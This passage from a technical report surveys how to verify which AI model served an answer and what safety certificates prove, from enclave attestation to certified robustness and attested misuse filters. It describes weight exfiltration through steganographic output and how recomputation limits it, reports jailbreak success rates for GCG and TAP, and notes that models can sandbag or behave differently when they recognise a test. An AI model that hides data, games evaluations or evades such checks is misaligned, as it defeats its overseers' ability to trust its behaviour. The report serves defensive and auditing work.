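The formula also assumes that the check never makes a mistake. If it detects only half of the false answers, the chance of catching the provider in the first example falls from 95 to about 78 per cent. False alarms matter more. If the check wrongly rejects 1 per cent of honest answers, an honest provider has a 95 per cent chance of at least one alarm in 300 checks. A single alarm is therefore weak evidence of cheating, and the verifier should look for more alarms than rounding differences would cause with an honest provider.

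Random checks also give little protection against a single targeted lie. If a provider falsified one summary in a million, 300 checks would have a 0.03 per cent chance of including it.

### Limiting hidden data in answers

Recomputation can also make it harder to smuggle weights out through the summaries, because once the seed is fixed, the stated model could rarely have produced more than one word at each position.

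*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) uses this as a defence. A trusted gateway logs every prompt, answer and seed. A separate server recomputes a random sample of the answers and flags any token too unlikely to result from normal rounding differences. To avoid detection, an intruder can use only the small variations that the check allows.

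For Qwen3-30B-A3B, this left the server able to hide less than 0.5 per cent of the information it could have hidden unchecked. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that stealing a one-terabyte model under heavy daily traffic would take more than 200 days instead of about one. The false-alarm rate is less certain, because the paper gives it as below 1 per cent in one place and 0.01 per cent in another.

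If the same share applied to the 8,500-bit ceiling calculated earlier for a 500-token summary, about 42 bits would remain. An intruder would then need about 26 billion summaries to copy a 70-billion-parameter model at full precision, but a single summary could still leak a ten-digit patient number.

The defence assumes that the intruder can't use timing or other side channels, alter the log, control the verifier or predict which answers the verifier will check. It also conflicts with the privacy measures in services such as Apple's, which delete each request after processing it. A log of every prompt would contain all the hospital's notes, so the log and the verifier would need the same protection as the model server.

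### Testing a service from outside

A customer with no access to the server can still send it questions and study the answers. Cai and colleagues tried several ways of doing this, and most failed when the change to the model was small or the provider tried to hide it.

Classifiers trained to tell a model's answers from those of its compressed version were between 48.7 and 51.7 per cent accurate, no better than guessing. In earlier work, classifiers had reached about 98 per cent when telling different models apart. Asking a model its name revealed at most its family and developer, and a hidden instruction could often make it give a false identity. Compression also barely changed benchmark scores. On one general-knowledge test, Llama-3-70B scored 78.2 per cent and its 8-bit version 77.8 per cent. A provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the full model.

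Model equality testing compares a set of the service's answers with a set from a trusted copy. If k(a, b) counts the positions at which two answers have the same token, the test calculates

D = average k(a, a′) + average k(b, b′) − 2 × average k(a, b)

where a and a′ come from the service and b and b′ from the trusted copy. D is close to zero if answers resemble each other as much across the two sets as within them. The test had some success with 70-billion-parameter models when the provider compressed every answer. When only 20 per cent came from the compressed version, it raised an alarm about 5 per cent of the time, the same rate as for an honest provider.

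*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) improves on this. For each prompt, the auditor takes one answer from the service and typically 100 from a trusted copy of the model, then ranks the service's answer among them by how likely it is under the trusted copy. If the service runs the stated model, every rank should occur equally often. The test was better at detecting a 4-bit version of Gemma-2-9b when its answers were mixed with those of the stated model. The auditor still needs a copy of the model, so a hospital could not use the test on a secret one.

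Some services also report the probability of each token, which gives a much stronger signal. In March 2025, Cai and colleagues found that several large providers, including Anthropic and Amazon's Bedrock, did not report these probabilities. A dishonest provider could stop reporting them.

These tests assess the service as a whole, so they can't show which model wrote a particular patient's summary. They are still useful to a customer whose provider offers no other evidence, especially for detecting a completely different model.

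| Method | What the hospital has to trust | Cost | Privacy | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave signature | The chip makers, the approved program and the physical security of the machine | A few per cent of throughput in well-tuned services | Can hide both the notes and the weights from the cloud provider | Forged reports; bugs in the approved program |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The cryptography, the circuit and the verifier's code | About 70 to 95 times the GPU time with FlashProve | Hides the weights from the person checking, but the prover sees the notes | Differences between the whole-number version and the original; with FlashProve, random sampling |
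| Recomputation | The verifier, its copy of the model and the secrecy of its random selection | One fast pass through the model for each answer checked | The verifier sees the notes and the weights | Rare or targeted changes; anything small enough to resemble rounding |
| Statistical tests | The trusted copy, and that the provider doesn't recognise the test questions | Many queries, and usually a copy of the model | Can use invented notes | Compressed models, occasional substitution and the origin of any single answer |

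## What a certificate can say about the model's behaviour

A hospital could have perfect proof of which model it used and still receive a thousand correctly signed summaries that leave out allergies. This is easy to miss because "attestation" has two meanings. Bursell's talk *Security for AI with Confidential Computing* uses it for a hardware signature over a hash of what is in memory, which is the sense used in this report so far. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* uses it for assurances about a model's performance, fairness or robustness, including paperwork for annual reviews. A supplier could truthfully call a model "attested" in either sense.

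### From genuine hardware to safe use

The claims in this table run from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Why the next claim doesn't follow |
|---|---|---|
| The hardware is genuine | The manufacturer's certificate for the signing key | Genuine hardware will run any code |
| This code ran | A measurement that matches a known build | The same code can load different weights |
| These weights ran | A hash of the weights in the report | Someone may have altered the prompt, the settings or the answer |
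| This answer resulted | An enclave signature, a zero-knowledge proof or recomputation | One answer says little about the others |
| The model passed this test | A signed test result | Users send inputs that the test left out |
| The model has this property on every input of a class | A mathematical certificate | Real inputs may fall outside the class, and the property may be the wrong one |
| The model is safe in use | Judgement, based on all of the above and on experience | |

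If the hospital can't inspect the code, it learns little even from the second claim, because a hash identifies a program without describing it. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) proposes using two public programs, each in an enclave. One builds the secret source code, and the other checks it, for example by scanning for security flaws. Both sign their results together with the hash of the source, so the hospital can link the running program to the scan without seeing the code. Imamura's prototype covers only the scan, using an existing tool for Python. The method also works for secret weights, with a safety test in place of the scan.

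### Running a safety test inside an enclave

The model company won't hand over its weights, and the tester doesn't want the company to see the questions, because a model trained on them could score well without being any safer. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of leaked test data in about half of the 31 models it examined.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, keep both secrets with a protocol in three steps:

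1. If the model is too big for the test machine, an enclave compresses it and signs the hashes of the full and compressed versions.
2. A fresh enclave publishes a public key with its attestation. The company and the tester each check the attestation, then upload the encrypted weights and the encrypted test. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, so that neither side's code can interfere with the program that reports the result. It signs one overall score together with the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions, and publishes this in a public log.
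3. The enclave that serves users fetches the score from the log and refuses to run if the model's hash doesn't match. It signs each answer along with the prompt, the model's hash and the score.

The hospital could therefore take a dangerous summary to a regulator and prove that it came from a model that had passed the test.

Schnabl and colleagues tried this with Llama-3.1-8B, quantised to 4 bits, in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. They used 500 prompts from each of three tests, covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic conversation.

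| | Enclave, 4 cores | Ordinary machine, 4 cores | L40S GPU, uncompressed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct on general knowledge | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The enclave cost about 48 times as much as a GPU. The paper gives a figure of 21.7 times, but that compares the ordinary machine with the GPU. Nearly all of the difference comes from running the model without a GPU, and Schnabl and colleagues expect a confidential GPU to reduce it to about five times. Even that estimate may be too high, given the small losses that others have measured on the H100.

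Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a company could test the compressed model and deploy the full one, using the signed hashes as evidence that the test is a valid approximation. However, the hashes show only that one model came from the other, and the two may behave differently.

### A trial with a commercial model

Trask and colleagues, most of whom work for Google or the non-profit OpenMined, ran such a test on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. They used an H100 in Google's cloud and questions from the safety benchmark AILuminate that no model had processed before. Staff at AVERI, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, encrypted the prompts and judged the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute supplied a second private set. An earlier trial in 2024 had used only GPT-2 and five rows of data.

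Google's inference code is also secret, and it could leak the questions. The plan was for Google to hide parts of the code while the enclave confirmed that those parts called only approved functions that can't reach the network, such as one that adds two tables of numbers. Doing this for Gemini's software proved too much work, so some of the code ran without inspection or approval, and AVERI accepted this. The builds of the enclave's operating system were not independently reproducible, and Google's own service signed and verified the attestation.

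AVERI therefore had to rely largely on trust in Google to keep the questions secret from the company. Even so, the arrangement makes the questions much less likely to leak into training data by accident than if AVERI had sent them through Google's ordinary service. The paper is evidence that two organisations can carry out the procedure, but it gives no scores, so readers can't use it to judge how safe Gemini is. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review delayed them more than computing speed did.

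### What a clean result proves

Suppose the enclave signs a perfect score, with no failures in n independent trials. A model with a true failure rate p would achieve this with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that to 5 per cent gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95 per cent confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 3,000 trials, p is about 0.1 per cent. At 10,000 summaries a day, a model with a clean result could still produce about ten bad ones. Showing that failures are rarer than one in a million would take about three million clean trials. Generating the answers, at 200 tokens each, would cost about $720 at the GPU price in the table, but writing three million independent questions and grading the answers would be far harder.

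Small tests also rank models unreliably. Of the enclave's 500 answers, 12 (2.4 per cent) were toxic, which is consistent with a true rate from about 1.4 to 4.1 per cent. All the toxicity figures in the table lie within that range.

The trials have to be independent. If the 3,000 prompts are 100 rewordings each of 30 questions, and the model treats all rewordings alike, the test amounts to 30 trials and the limit rises to about 9.5 per cent.

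The limit on the failure rate also depends on how many failures the grader catches. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama Guard 3, a model that labels text as safe or unsafe, caught only 54 per cent of the unsafe examples in its test. If a grader catches only that share of failures, 3,000 apparently clean trials put the limit at about 0.18 per cent.

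A company can also repeat the test until its model passes by chance. A model that fails 0.1 per cent of the time has a 5 per cent chance of passing 3,000 trials without a failure. If the company takes the test 27 times, with new questions each time, it has a 75 per cent chance of getting at least one clean certificate. Twenty-seven attempts is a realistic number, since Trask and colleagues cite a leading laboratory that tried 27 private versions of a model on a public ranking and published the best. Imamura warns that a developer may show only its favourable audits, and advises customers to specify the audits they require. A public log of every test started, including those the company abandons, would help more.

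Test certificates can also expire. If the manufacturer revokes the firmware version that signed a result, the company must rerun the test on a repaired machine. Attackers have extracted signing keys with cheap equipment, so Imamura also recommends that a neutral party host the test, so that nobody with a reason to cheat can touch the hardware.

### Attackers, and models that recognise a test

The 0.1 per cent limit applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs. Suppose 2 per cent of the hospital's notes come from scanned handwriting, which the test didn't include, and the model fails on all of them. The true failure rate is then about 2.1 per cent, roughly 20 times the certified limit.

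An attacker makes this worse by searching for inputs that make the model fail. GCG is a program that uses a model's weights to find text that defeats its safeguards. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GCG succeeded against Llama-3-8B in 84.2 per cent of attempts. Keeping the weights secret helps only a little, because TAP, an attack that needs only the model's answers, succeeded in 68.9 per cent. A random sample of ordinary questions might contain no such text at all, so a clean score on one is almost no evidence that the model resists these attacks.

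The model itself may also behave differently in tests than in real use. Schnabl and colleagues cite research showing that language models can deliberately underperform on evaluations. A model could also refuse dangerous requests that look like test questions but answer other dangerous requests. Its weights would be the same in both cases, so every hash and signature would remain valid.

An enclave can remove some of the clues that a model is being tested. The tester can keep the questions out of the training data and send them through the same serving program that users reach, mixed with ordinary requests. The wording of a question may still reveal the test. Trask and colleagues speculate that attestation could stop a model that tampers with its own weights or test software, because the hash would no longer match. This would require repeated measurement while the program runs, since a launch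 measurement never changes. Even repeated measurement wouldn't detect a model that recognises the test but doesn't alter any files.

### Proving a property for a whole class of inputs

A mathematical certificate covers every input in a defined class, including those an attacker would choose, without relying on sampling. One approach, neural-network verification, tracks ranges of values through the network. If a is between 0.4 and 0.6 and b is between 0.1 and 0.3, then 2a − b must be between 0.5 and 1.1. A verifier repeats this for every layer. If the lowest possible score for "safe" is still above the highest possible score for "unsafe", no input in the starting range can change the label. The ranges usually widen with each layer until those for the two scores overlap, so this simple method works poorly for large networks.

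Randomised smoothing works with a network of any design. Take a filter that labels images as safe or unsafe. The service makes many copies of an image, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, labels each copy and uses the most common label. Let p_A be the probability of that label under the noise, p_B the probability of the runner-up, and Φ the cumulative normal distribution. The label can't change if someone alters the image by less than the radius

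R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here the size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixels. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1,

R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker reaches this limit by changing one value by 0.64 or 10,000 values by 0.0064 each.

The formula works because altering an image by a distance d moves all its noisy copies by d. At worst, this lowers the first label's probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ) and raises the runner-up's to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + d/σ). In the example, the first label stays ahead until d = 0.64, where both of these probabilities reach 50 per cent.

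The service has to estimate the probabilities by sampling, so each certificate has a small chance of being wrong. A certificate usually requires tens to hundreds of thousands of noisy samples for each input, according to *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025). The paper extends smoothing to models that take both images and text, and analyses how the certified radius depends on the number of samples. Its certificates cover changes to the image but not to the text.

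### Why text is harder to certify

A number can't be added to a word, so methods for text change or remove words instead. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes SmoothLLM, an early method that randomly alters copies of a prompt and combines the model's responses. Among later variants, *AdaptDel* (2025) deletes parts of the text at an adjustable rate, and *CluCERT* (2025) adds a step that removes noise.

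Cheng and colleagues hide tokens. For a prompt of N tokens, their system shows the model a random k of them, asks whether it would refuse, and repeats this many times to get a majority decision. If an attacker changes r tokens, the chance that the model sees none of them is

ρ = C(N − r, k) / C(N, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The attacker can affect only the remaining share, 1 − ρ. At worst, that whole share moves from one decision to the other, so the majority is certain to hold only if

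p_A − p_B > 2(1 − ρ)

This is the condition that their proof supports, but their theorem states a weaker one, p_A − p_B > 1 − 2ρ. If the model sees 70 per cent of the tokens, as Cheng and colleagues recommend, and the attacker changes one, ρ is 0.3 and the condition supported by the proof requires a margin above 1.4. A difference between two probabilities can't exceed 1, so the proof certifies nothing at this setting.

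| Share of tokens shown | Most changes the proof could cover in a 100-token prompt | Median radius reported | Score on general knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 tokens | 28 tokens | 34.2% |
| 30% | 1 token | 21 tokens | 56.1% |
| 50% | None | 15 tokens | 65.8% |
| 70% | None | 8 tokens | 67.9% |

Even by the corrected calculation, protection against six changed tokens would halve the model's score. The method may still be a good practical defence. With 70 per cent of the tokens shown, it reduced GCG's success rate from 84.2 to 1.2 per cent, but this test doesn't rule out a better attack.

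A correct radius would also not cover the most obvious attack, which is to make the same request in completely different words. Stability is often undesirable for the hospital's summaries. Deleting "no" from "no penicillin allergy" changes one token, and the summary should change too. Smoothing suits a filter that gives a yes-or-no decision better than a model that writes text.

### Filtering misuse when the operator can't read the prompts

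Since neither tests nor proofs rule out dangerous answers, companies also watch how people use their models. Software scans conversations for misuse, staff review some of them, and the company may report a user to the police. Confidential inference prevents the company from doing any of this in the usual way.

Meta faced this problem with Incognito Chat, which it announced in May 2026 for WhatsApp and its AI app. *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (2026) explains that safety filters run inside the enclave next to the model and can trigger a refusal. They can also temporarily block a user who repeatedly tries to get around them. Meta sets the filters' thresholds but never sees the prompt, the filter's decision or the refusal. Its staff can review a message only if the user reports it.

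The case for this design is that preventing misuse doesn't require anyone to read everybody's chats. In an essay on TEEs written as a MIRI fellow, Gloria Z suggests instead requiring every request to pass through access controls, filters and logging. Tetali, an OpenAI engineer, argues in the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy* that these techniques can support strong safeguards without routine human access, and that technical guarantees are easier to audit than a written policy.

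Jin and colleagues built a system that lets users check that a filter ran. A public program in the enclave contains the filter and passes every message to and from the developer's secret agent. For each response, the enclave signs a hash of the prompt and the response along with the program's measurement. Their checks caught every change they made to the filter's code, the signed report or the response. Responses took 25 to 38 per cent longer. The machine cost 18.5 times as much per hour as the small server they would otherwise have used, mainly because the enclave needed far more memory.

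In this prototype, the enclave called the filter and the language model over the internet, and outside companies ran both. The signature therefore proves that the program requested a safety check but doesn't identify the weights that performed it. The prototype also offers no privacy from those companies. A private service would have to run both models inside the boundary, as Meta does.

### Objections to an attested filter

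How useful it is to prove that a filter ran depends on how well the filter works. In tests by Jin and colleagues, Llama Guard 3 missed 46 per cent of the unsafe examples, and 41 per cent of the examples it flagged were harmless. Filtering is also less reliable against role play, new evasion tricks and requests that build up over several messages. If the service keeps no record of a chat after it ends, someone can split a harmful project across many chats that each look harmless.

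Publishing the filter so that users can verify it also lets attackers practise against it. Jin and colleagues warn that a dishonest developer could also practise against it, then advertise the proof as a guarantee of safety. As a compromise, Imamura's method keeps the filter secret and has an enclave certify its score on an agreed test. Users would then know how well the filter did on that test but not what else it blocks.

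Without human review, nobody at the company can correct a wrongful block or investigate an incident. Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems. *Meta AI's Incognito Chat*, a commentary on the launch, accepts that safety work based on human review becomes harder but considers this the right choice. *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* notes that recent lawsuits against chatbot companies depend on what the company knew or should have known, so a company that can't read conversations may escape liability for them.

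Privacy advocates have the opposite worry. A reader of Gloria Z's essay objected that "privacy-preserving" monitoring is only a short step from government surveillance, and that some people will take any chance to go that far. Someone could, for example, alter the filter to report users. Attestation can show whether the filter in use has a channel for sending reports, and a public log would reveal a new version that added one, but neither would stop a government from requiring that version. Another reader replied that most people already confide in services whose owners can read everything.

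Much of this dispute concerns services for the general public. A hospital could keep its own encrypted record of its staff's prompts and review suspicious ones, since it is entitled to read its own notes. The model company would then need a contract or an attested filter to protect against misuse by the hospital.

### What auditors and treaty parties could check

A regulator could verify much of this without seeing either side's secrets. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), the enclave signs hashes of the weights, the inputs, the output and the rules on what information may leave. The regulator recomputes the hashes of anything it is allowed to see. For a secret system prompt or database, the owner publishes a commitment in advance, and the regulator checks that the signed hash matches it. The regulator could then establish that a company used the approved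 model and filter for a disputed answer.

Governments that agreed to limit dangerous AI would want similar evidence from each other. They might allow only listed models to run, or require every model to pass certain tests before release. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) says that confidential computing may be highly applicable to such agreements. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers the technical problem of running basic evaluations securely nearly solved in theory, but doubts that current hardware is secure enough for use between states. It also expects that the science of evaluation will have to improve substantially before test results can support strong guarantees.

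The hardware problem is worse here than in the hospital's case, because the government under inspection owns the building and can take the machines apart with far better equipment than a cheap memory interposer. The other side would also have to trust a chip designed and made in a rival's country. Gloria Z thinks the biggest problem is that hardware is difficult to audit.

Attestation also covers only the machines that take part. A government could present valid certificates for 10,000 declared chips while training a forbidden model on 10,000 hidden ones. Finding the hidden chips would require other evidence, such as sales records, electricity use and inspections.
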